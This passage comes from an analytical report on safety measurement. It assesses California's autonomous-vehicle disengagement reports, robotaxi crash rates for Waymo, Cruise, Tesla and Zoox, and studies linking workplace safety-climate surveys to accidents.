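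Only Waymo and Cruise had enough crashes for a useful comparison. In 2019 Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise drove 12,221, yet over the five years Cruise's cars crashed more than four times as often per mile. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco and Waymo mainly in the more suburban Santa Clara County, so the streets may explain more of the difference in crashes than the software does. But busier streets should also have led to more disengagements. Either Cruise's software was good enough to compensate, or its drivers took over less readily, or it counted fewer of their takeovers.

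Song and colleagues also worked out the order of events in each crash. In 92% of the 168 crashes, another road user ran into the self-driving car, often after it had stopped. Only 41 crashes involved a disengagement. Test drivers initiated 19 of these disengagements as a precaution, and 16 were reactions to someone else's reckless behaviour. Another three followed an unwanted movement by the car, two were planned parts of a test, and one was the driver's mistake.

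The researchers concluded that faults in perception, hardware or software caused none of the 41. That may be too strong, because it is hard to see how a car makes an unwanted movement without some fault in the system. Still, the contrast with disengagements in general is large, since Song and colleagues cite an earlier study in which system problems caused 89% of them.

The most common faults in disengagement reports were therefore rarely the ones that preceded crashes. But a test driver who takes over in time prevents the crash, so the most dangerous faults may be missing from the crash data. Those faults could still cause crashes once nobody is at the wheel.

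For the same reason, forecasting crashes from a disengagement rate requires knowing how many takeovers prevented a crash. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attempts such a forecast by treating one Waymo disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles. This assumes that between one in 12 and one in 50 disengagements would have ended in an accident, which the state's reports cannot confirm. *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* points out that Cruise would hardly have been preparing to open a public driverless service if it expected a likely crash every 40,000 miles. That would be more than five times the crash rate of American passenger cars in 2018.

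### Why the number misleads

As with incident counts, dividing by miles does not correct for differences in reporting. Differences in the share of takeovers that each company counts could change the ranking. Zoox's lead over Waymo would disappear if the share Waymo counted was a little over three times Zoox's, and the public files do not show whether it was. Song and colleagues found that some disengagements in companies' crash reports were missing from their annual disengagement reports. If companies left out takeovers that came just before a collision, they could easily have left out less dramatic ones.

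Disengagements per mile depend partly on where a company tests. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, complained in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* that the measure encouraged companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places. Adjusting for this is difficult because it isn't obvious which places are easier. Ward cites a study of reports up to 2018 that found fewer disengagements on ordinary streets than on freeways, although city driving is usually thought to be harder.

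Disengagement figures also depend on the test drivers, who initiated 80% of disengagements in another study that Ward cites, sometimes because they felt uncomfortable and sometimes as a precaution. A company can improve its figure without changing the software by telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that disengagements may also fall as drivers come to trust the car. In both cases the company looks safer, even though its tests may be getting more dangerous.

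The reports also left out most of what the public would want to know about. They covered tests on California's public roads, but not simulations, private tracks, other states or commercial services. Tesla did not have to report on its "Full Self-Driving" system because a human must supervise it at all times. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's commercial service gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. The old rule would not have required Waymo to report any disengagements from those rides.

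Once a company has moved its proven software into a commercial service, its remaining tests may mostly involve new vehicles, new software and unfamiliar roads. This could explain why Waymo's figure was lower in 2025 than in 2020. Waymo made a similar argument in 2021, when it still topped the ranking. It said its tests were so varied that a year's disengagement rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance".

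When a self-reported number affects a company's reputation, the company can improve the number by fixing faults or by counting fewer of them. Counting fewer is easier, and outsiders cannot easily tell which the company has done. Companies that counted every cautious takeover were therefore at a disadvantage in the ranking. Toyota reported 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles in 2020, which probably reflects what it was testing and how it counted more than the quality of its engineering. A frontier AI developer that publishes every case of misbehaviour it finds in its own models similarly risks looking less safe than competitors that search less thoroughly or publish less.

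### What the reports were good for

The strongest argument for using disengagement reports is that they can show how one company changes over time. Hong and colleagues fit a separate curve to each company's disengagements to see whether its system is becoming more reliable. If a company keeps the same definition of a disengagement, similar routes and the same instructions to drivers, the biases in its reports stay roughly constant, and the trend is evidence of how its system's reliability is changing.

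Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, so its disengagement rate more than tripled. Without the reports, nobody outside Nuro would have known to ask why. But the totals do not show whether its software became worse, its routes became harder or its drivers became more careful.

Disengagements that the system initiates are worth examining separately, because a company cannot reduce them by telling its drivers to be patient. Another study that Ward cites found that these disengagements tended to fall as companies gained experience, while the rate of driver takeovers remained high.

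Very large gaps between companies were probably informative too. Robohub judged from the 2018 reports that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers that suggested real capability, and both went on to run driverless taxi services in San Francisco. As with hospitals and car makers, the measure may have identified a leading group without correctly ranking the companies within it. Those companies had advanced technology, but their cars were not necessarily safe.

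### California's new measures

California dropped disengagement reports in rules adopted on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the measures that replace them, and the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) specifies who must report each one.

| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
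|---|---|---|
| System failures | A human takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver, and deployed cars that need a human ready to take over |
| Immobilised vehicles | A driverless car gets stuck | Driverless tests and deployed driverless cars |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Tests with or without a driver |
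| Miles travelled | Distance driven in autonomous mode | All tests and deployed cars |

Companies must also report crashes and, since July, any notices that police issue when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law.

According to Mondaq's *Californian autonomous vehicles get a revised regulatory load*, the DMV's 2025 proposal would have required companies to report disengagements every month. The industry objected that many disengagements were routine or discretionary, and that they had a weaker link to safety than system failures or immobilised vehicles. The DMV agreed and dropped disengagement reporting, writing that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. The companies had an obvious interest in ending reports that embarrassed some of them, but the crash data give their argument some support.

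The new measures solve only some of the old problems. A company still has to judge whether a driver took over because of a malfunction, and a takeover may not count if a careful driver steps in before the malfunction is obvious. Hard braking is more objective because the car's sensors record it, but companies don't have to report it for their commercial services. The most useful addition is probably the mileage of those services, which outsiders can combine with crash reports to calculate a failure rate for the cars the public rides in.

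The first monthly reports were due on 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly reports by 30 September. As of early December, the DMV does not appear to have published any company's figures. The new figures will not continue the old series, so readers will not be able to track a company's progress across the change.

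## Robotaxi crash rates by company

Passengers and pedestrians care about crashes more than disengagements. American companies have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021, but checking whether the robotaxi companies with the best safety reputations have the fewest crashes per mile also requires knowing how far each company's cars drove. Most of the companies don't publish this.

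### Crash reports without miles

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021, and as of May 2026 it applied to 106 manufacturers and operators. These companies must report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so they cannot avoid a report by switching the system off at the last moment. The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which need a driver's constant attention, but it requires reports only of their more serious crashes.

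At first, companies running self-driving cars had to report any physical contact. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the threshold. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies now have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. They report other crashes monthly, but only if they expect more than $1,000 of damage, their car was the only vehicle in the crash, or their car hit something rather than being hit.

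According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another driver bumps its robotaxi, does less than $1,000 of damage and causes nothing worse. The amendment also ended the requirement to file a monthly report when there was nothing to report, so a month without reports may now mean that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

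NHTSA's crash-reporting order has never required companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. The published crash counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. When NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026, it declined to add a mileage requirement. It said that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that reporting mileage would add to the burden on companies. NHTSA can still ask for a company's mileage when it investigates.

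As in California's earlier crash reports, other vehicles often hit the automated car. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) describes 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In 94% of the sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the other vehicle hit the automated one. The automated car can still be partly at fault, because stopping in an awkward place makes it easier to hit.

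### Waymo compared with human drivers

The most careful analysis of these reports comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 records of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies filed updates as new records and because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each reported every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.

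The researchers then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They dropped two more because the descriptions were too incomplete, leaving 736 crashes.

These 736 crashes were still not comparable with human drivers' crashes, because the human figures come from police reports and Americans leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the remaining crashes until they did.

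They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. Counting both answers, they judged only 22% of the crashes likely to be police-reportable. The share was low because companies then had to report any contact, and the automated car was standing still in more than half of the crashes. The judgments are subjective, but they fit the other information in the records. Companies mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest.

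| Company | Crashes after cleaning | Likely police-reportable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 18% |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 35% |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 19% |

Waymo had more police-reportable crashes than all the other companies combined, but only Waymo had published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Nobody was at the wheel in 64 of its 89 crashes. Its cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%.

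The table gives the results by city. The ranges are 95% ranges worked out from the number of crashes in each city.

| City | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 |
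| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 |

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, but two crashes are too few to support a conclusion. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix, and human drivers' miles were spread differently across the cities, but this did not distort the overall figure. At each city's human rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes instead of 64, a 67% reduction.

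Other differences are harder to remove. The human figures cover whole urban areas, including places Waymo did not serve. About half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, but its car was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person.

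The mileage comes from Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). But by this measure, Waymo's cars are better than human drivers unless the company overstated its mileage about threefold.

Waymo's latest figures, also self-reported, cover 271 million driverless miles in five cities through June 2026. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports the company's claim of 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% figure is close to the IIHS researchers' 81%, although they counted injury crashes differently and looked at an earlier period.

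### Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco

The IIHS researchers could not calculate a rate for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. However, California's regulators had collected some mileage data from both companies. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used these data to compare the companies' non-freeway driving in San Francisco over roughly the same period. The driverless miles date from March 2022 to August 2023.

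| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,045 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,021 | 17 | 63.9 |
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139,048,544 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Ride-hail drivers, University of Michigan estimate | 5,424,077 | 196 | 36.2 |
| Ride-hail drivers, Virginia Tech estimate | 415,901 | 21 | 50.5 |

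Waymo's rate here is 11 times the 1.28 that Teoh and colleagues calculated, mainly because Chen and Shladover counted every reported contact.

Cruise's two services together had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, or 61 per million miles, more than four times Waymo's rate. The 95% ranges for these rates are 44 to 81 for Cruise and 8 to 24 for Waymo, so chance does not explain the gap. Chen and Shladover still thought the samples were too small to show whether either company was safer than human drivers. Estimates for human drivers also ranged from 15.5 to 50.5, partly because Uber drivers may not have reported every minor crash to the company.

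The main weakness in these figures is that the state's files may not include all of Cruise's driving, since Cruise had published its own comparison covering its first million miles. If Cruise had driven twice the recorded mileage, its rate would be 30 crashes per million miles. It would need more than four times the recorded mileage to match Waymo's rate.

The IIHS crash counts also indicate that Cruise's crash rate was almost certainly higher than Waymo's, though nobody outside Cruise can say by how much. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars. To match Waymo's rate of 1.28 per million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive 32 million driverless miles by October 2023. Waymo had driven only about 10 million by the end of that year.

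Cruise, however, claimed to have 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It compared itself with an estimate that humans crash once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million miles. Researchers had produced this estimate by combining the Michigan and Virginia Tech data, yet it is higher than the estimate from either source alone, and Chen and Shladover suspected that some crashes had been counted twice. Cruise's claim implies that it had about 23 crashes per million miles, which would be almost 50% more than the 15.5 for Uber's human drivers.

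### Tesla's uncertain rate

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives the number of crashes but not the number of miles. Gizmodo's *Tesla Robotaxis Reportedly Crashing at a Rate That's 4x Higher Than Humans* (2026) explains that the news site Electrek estimated the mileage from a Tesla earnings report, which showed about 700,000 paid miles up to November 2025. Electrek assumed the total had passed 800,000 by mid-January.

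Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is 17.5 per million miles. For counts this small, an exact Poisson calculation is better than the rough rule of twice the square root of the count. It gives a 95% range of 7.7 to 23.5 for the true average number of crashes, or about 10 to 29 per million miles.

*Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) was among the articles reporting that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers. The comparison used Tesla's own estimate that an average American driver has a minor crash every 229,000 miles. But some of the robotaxi crashes were so minor that few human drivers would have reported them to anyone. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* lists the five newest, and in two of them a car backed into an object at 1 or 2 miles per hour.

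If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were police-reportable, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla had about three such crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, with a 95% range of about 0.8 to 11. That range includes both Waymo's rate of 1.28 and the human rate of 4.06, so on these numbers Tesla's service could have been as safe as Waymo's or more than twice as dangerous as human drivers.

The 22% is only an illustration, because the true share of Tesla's reported crashes that were serious enough for the police could be very different. The share was 35% for Cruise and 18% for Waymo, and it ranged from 13% in Los Angeles to 33% in Phoenix. The 22% also comes from a period when companies had to report every contact. Tesla's service started just after the 2025 amendment removed many of the mildest crashes, so its share should be higher. Nobody could check this at the time because Tesla had redacted its crash descriptions.

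Tesla began removing the safety monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post based on newer federal data released in November 2026, counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. It puts the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million miles up to the end of September. The table repeats the calculation with the driverless figures, rounding the mileage to 2 million.

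| | With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | Driverless, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Estimated miles | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 17.5 (10 to 29) | 12 (8 to 18) |
| Police-reportable crashes, if 22% | 3 | 5 |
| Police-reportable crashes per million miles | 3.8 (0.8 to 11) | 2.5 (0.8 to 5.8) |

The newer range is narrower but still includes both Waymo's rate and the human one. It accounts only for chance, not for errors in the mileage. DSHR's Blog (2026) reported in August that Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 driverless miles in the year since its launch. If both mileage figures are right, Tesla drove most of its driverless miles in the last few months of the period. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles, because the driverless cars went from three crashes a month between May and July to nine in August and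 six in September. But with most of the miles driven in those last months, the crash rate per mile would have fallen.

Comparing all reported crashes requires no guess about how many were serious. The IIHS sample included 372 driverless Waymo crashes of any severity, or 7.4 per million miles. Tesla's rate was higher, at 12 per million, even though Tesla reported under rules that leave out many minor crashes. Tesla's rate might be lower under the IIHS researchers' exclusions, which removed a quarter of their cases, including incidents on private property. Removing the same share of Tesla's crashes would leave about 9 per million, with a range of 5 to 14. Tesla's rate was probably higher than Waymo's, but the evidence is not strong.

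Tesla's service is also much younger. Waymo's cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles over their first million driverless miles in San Francisco, about the same as Tesla's rate now. Waymo was then driving in a difficult city and had to report any contact, however minor, so the similar rates do not show that Tesla's cars now drive as safely as Waymo's did in 2023. But a company's early crash rate may be a poor predictor of its later one.

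In five of Tesla's 43 crashes, a remote employee had taken control of the car, usually because it had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. A passenger would reasonably count these crashes against the service, but an engineer judging the software might exclude them, even though a person was often driving because the software had failed to continue.

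The crash count may soon become harder to interpret, because Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, has crashed both in service and in tests. It launched in autumn 2026, and *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers its first two months. Four of the eight crashes happened during driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. Dividing all eight by the service's mileage would therefore overstate how often the service crashes.

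### Whether reputations matched the records

No public survey or expert ranking seems to have compared the safety reputations of all four companies, so they have to be inferred from what regulators, journalists and politicians said and did. This is much weaker evidence than the owner surveys available for ordinary cars.

Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates differed by a factor of about four, but in the summer of 2023 an outsider who relied on rankings and permits would have seen both companies as leaders, with little difference between them. Cruise had the best disengagement figures for 2022, and in August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, though many residents objected after a series of incidents.

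Cruise did not fully report the October 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues name it as one of two crashes that reduced public confidence and shut down a self-driving programme. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. After October 2023, Cruise's reputation matched its poor record, but too late for people to use it as a warning. Chen and Shladover had submitted the first version of their paper on 1 August, so crash and mileage data that people could have used as a warning were already public.

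Opinions of Tesla's safety differ. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal note that Tesla's finance chief reportedly called cars using its Full Self-Driving software "10x safer" than human-driven ones. They also quote a former Tesla worker who had labelled videos from these cars and would not ride in a robotaxi even if paid. That software is sold to car owners, who must supervise it. The robotaxis use a modified version, so neither opinion is directly about the robotaxi service. Tesla's crash data are also too uncertain to show which view is more accurate.

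Zoox had the best disengagement figures of the three companies compared for 2025, but there is no driverless crash rate to compare with them. All the crashes that Teoh and colleagues could identify as driverless involved Waymo or Cruise cars, so Zoox's ten police-reportable crashes provide almost no evidence about how safe its cars are without a driver.

On the available evidence, Waymo probably has the lowest crash rate, followed by Tesla and then Cruise. Zoox's rate is unknown. Waymo's good reputation fits its low rate. Cruise's reputation didn't match its crash record in the summer of 2023 but did by the end of the year, so the apparent agreement between reputation and record depends on the date chosen.

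Even reliable crash rates and reputation scores for four companies would be weak evidence that reputation predicts crash rates. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. They would match perfectly or differ only by a swap of two neighbouring companies one time in six. With three companies, a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. Only Waymo and Cruise have crash rates from the same city and roughly the same period, and reputation would put two companies in the right order by chance half the time.

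### Openness as a signal

Outsiders can see how much each company discloses even when they cannot calculate its crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless miles by city. Other companies have published little or nothing. Tesla has given occasional totals, and Cruise's mileage came from reports that California required.

The companies also differ in what they let the public read about each crash. They can ask NHTSA to withhold the written description, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Gizmodo reported in February 2026 that Tesla had blacked out its descriptions for every robotaxi crash, while Waymo and Zoox had not. Other companies have also withheld details. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the descriptions from 2021 to 2024 had something removed, and that some were blank.

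Tesla has since become more open about its robotaxis. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, could use Tesla's reports in July 2026 to describe a collision that happened while a remote operator was controlling the car. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a report from September, when a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. The federal form lists this as a crash with a minor injury and hospitalisation, and without the description a reader would probably imagine something worse. However, federal records of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems were still redacted in November, according to Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

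A company whose cars rarely crash benefits from publishing its mileage, so companies that don't publish are more likely to have poor results. But they may also be protecting commercial plans, following cautious legal advice, or waiting until they have driven far enough to calculate a meaningful crash rate. Among these four companies, only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and has a low crash rate, and one case cannot show that openness predicts safety.

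Whether outsiders can check a company's safety claims is probably more informative than how many claims it makes. Cruise, Tesla and Waymo all announced that their technology was much safer than human drivers. Waymo also published the mileage its claim was based on, and IIHS researchers reached a similar result with their own method. Cruise's claim looked weak when Chen and Shladover used other data. Markey and Blumenthal point out that Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which includes many milder crashes. Tesla also counted a crash only if its software was on within five seconds before impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds.

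The two senators asked NHTSA to make every company report its miles. California's new rules will require this in the state, but Tesla does not have permission to run a driverless service there. NHTSA plans to turn the crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation, which will give it another chance to ask for mileage.

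## Surveys of safety climate and management practice

Employees usually know more about a company's safety than outsiders do, because they can see whether managers delay work to fix a fault and whether anybody acts on a complaint. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure employees' shared view of safety, called the safety climate, and compare the answers with accident records. Safety climate differs from reputation because outsiders rarely see the results. But if employees' opinions predict accidents only weakly, outsiders' opinions will probably predict them even less well.

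### How a climate survey works

In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (2014), Bergman, Payne and colleagues used a fairly typical questionnaire at a multinational chemical manufacturer. Employees rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. One was "My supervisor insists we wear our protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable." Another was about whether managers stay strict on safety when work falls behind schedule. Each person's score is the average of their answers, and a site's score is the average across everyone who responds there.

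Employees at the same site largely agreed about its safety climate, but the sites differed little from one another, with only about 2% of the variation in individual answers occurring between sites. The site averages were still stable because there were nearly 180 respondents per site. These averages had a mean of 4.09 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

Researchers then match each site's score with its accident records. The score is a forecast only if the survey comes before the accidents. Otherwise, employees may have given low scores because they had just seen a colleague get hurt. According to Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, most research on safety climate uses past accidents, probably because the records already exist. Some researchers ask about climate and injuries in a single questionnaire. One such study, of building workers in Ethiopia, *Association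 between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, acknowledges that this cannot show which influenced the other.

### Forty-two chemical sites

Bergman and colleagues used 7,467 survey responses collected from 42 sites in 12 countries over one month in 2007. They linked these to more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before the survey and the two years after it. The company classed incidents as minor if they involved first aid or less than $10,000 of damage, and as serious if they involved injuries such as broken bones, or damage of $10,000 to $150,000. The study did not analyse deaths, permanent disabilities or costlier accidents because they were too rare.

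The researchers calculated the share of the variation in incident rates between sites that the climate score explained, after controlling for the danger of the chemical process, the region, the proportion of staff in operations, length of service and the survey's response rate. They repeated this for increasingly long periods after the survey.

| Period after the survey | Minor incidents: variation explained by climate | Serious incidents: variation explained by climate |
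|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| First 2 months | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| First 3 months | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| First 4 months | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| First 6 months | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| First 12 months | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| First 24 months | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Sites with better scores had fewer minor incidents throughout the two years. The researchers concluded that the scores predict serious incidents for only three months, and they advised companies to repeat the survey at least every quarter.

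The evidence for this expiry date is weak. The 42 sites had 200 serious incidents between them in the year after the survey, or about 17 a month, so the first-month figure depends on very few events. The researchers also tested 24 periods for each of four types of incident, and this figure was the largest of the 96 results. They judged results by size instead of statistical significance, because 42 sites are too few for most effects to reach significance.

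The other two types were near misses and "learning events", which employees could report if they thought others might learn from them. Climate scores predicted almost none of the variation in either. Sites that take safety seriously may have fewer near misses but report a larger share of them, which would hide a real relation between climate and near misses.

Sites with more incidents in the year before the survey also had worse climate scores. Together, the four types of incident explained about 15% of the variation in site scores, so a company's accident records already contain part of what a climate survey measures.

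Those records also predicted later incidents much better than the survey did. The number of serious incidents at a site in the year before the survey had a correlation of 0.71 with the number in the year after. The climate score had a correlation of 0.08 with that later number, meaning that sites with better scores tended to have very slightly more incidents. The published averages show that these are raw counts, so some of the 0.71 reflects large sites having more incidents every year.

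### Fires and chemical releases

Payne and colleagues seem to have used the same 2007 survey, because both papers report 8,198 responses before exclusions. But they looked at different questions and counted only fires and explosions, releases into the environment, and property damage, which resemble product failures more than injuries do. For each of 62 sites, they compared responses to 12 statements about how well the site managed dangerous processes with its incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. A few of the statements came from the survey that investigators ran at BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion.

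For environmental releases, the researchers calculated 48 correlations between agreement with a survey statement and later incidents. Three were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. But one of the three was so strong that chance would be unlikely to produce it even among 48 correlations. Sites where employees agreed that "we do a good job of routine housekeeping" had fewer of the more serious releases the next year, with a correlation of −0.42. The same statement also predicted minor fires.

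By contrast, later serious releases had almost no relation to whether employees thought that managers focused on process safety in audits or that the site investigated every incident seriously. Employees can see whether a site is tidy, but they may have to guess how good its investigations are. The result is tentative because Payne and colleagues do not seem to have adjusted the incident counts for site size.

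### Surveys before and after accidents

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It separates studies in which the survey came before the injuries from those in which it came after. It also separates the average climate of a group (a work team or a whole site) from one individual's opinion. It compares its results with an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, who separated studies by timing but combined groups with individuals. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries.

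| Meta-analysis | Survey before injuries | Survey after injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Beus and colleagues, groups | −0.24 (11 results) | −0.29 (10 results) |
| Beus and colleagues, individuals | too few studies | −0.16 (32 results) |
| Clarke, groups and individuals combined | −0.33 | −0.22 |

The two meta-analyses disagree about which order gives the stronger relation, but the differences are small. Both found that climate somewhat predicts later injuries. A correlation of −0.24 means that climate explains about 6% of the variation in later injuries. If scores and injury rates follow roughly normal distributions, the better-scoring of two workplaces would have fewer injuries about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

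The average also hides large differences between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a particular setting could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18. The most dependable part of the questionnaires was employees' view of how committed managers were to safety. Its correlation with later injuries was −0.30 and varied much less between studies. In Payne and colleagues' results, however, a practical question about housekeeping did best. The difference may be due to the type of accident, since a manager's attitude could affect whether workers wear goggles more than whether a valve leaks.

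The under-reporting that Probst and colleagues found in organisations with a poor climate probably makes all these correlations look weaker than they are.

Beus and colleagues also found that surveys predicted injuries less well in studies that counted injuries over longer periods, which supports the idea that survey results go out of date. But survey answers did predict accidents in a Danish study, *Is perception of safety climate a relevant predictor for occupational accidents?* (2018), which followed 3,864 manual workers for two years after they answered five questions about safety climate in 2012. At the end of the two years, those who had reported three or more problems had 2.2 times the odds of having had an accident in the past year that kept them off work for more than a day, compared with those who had reported none. The researchers adjusted for occupation and earlier accidents.

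The Danish study compared individual workers, many of whom probably stayed in the same jobs with the same hazards. A forecast about a worker in a dangerous job could therefore stay accurate for years, while a forecast about which of a company's sites will have the next serious accident becomes unreliable within months. The workers also reported both the safety climate and the accidents, so some of the relation between the two could exist because some people notice or remember more problems than others.

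In some studies, survey scores don't predict injuries. Chenhall (2010), in *Assessing Safety Culture, Values, Practices, and Outcomes*, surveyed employees at eight plants of one company about its values, leadership, motivation, communication and use of accident information. None of the scores predicted the plants' injury, lost-time or severity rates for 2009. But with eight plants, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a relation as strong as those in the meta-analyses.

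### Allowing for dangerous work

Comparing sites within one company avoids a problem with comparing companies in different industries. Roofers get hurt more often than accountants, and they may also rate their employer's safety lower. Safety climate would then correlate with injuries even if it had no effect on them.

*The relationship between safety climate and injury rates across industries* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2006) compared employees' answers to 14 questions about safety climate at 33 American companies, from builders to property managers, with the injury claims each company's workers had made in the two years before the survey. Companies with better climates had fewer claims, and the published test statistics imply a correlation of about −0.5. When the researchers adjusted for the national injury rate in each company's industry, the estimated effect of climate on claims per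 100 employees shrank from −0.47 to −0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Safety climate could still have a moderate benefit, because the 95% range for the adjusted effect runs from about −0.36 to 0.26. Smith and colleagues also suggest that they may have adjusted too much, since an industry's injury rate partly reflects how well its companies manage safety.

In the paper's averages for 16 industry groups, better climate scores went with slightly more claims per worker (a correlation of about 0.2). Poor climates in dangerous industries may therefore not fully explain the original result.

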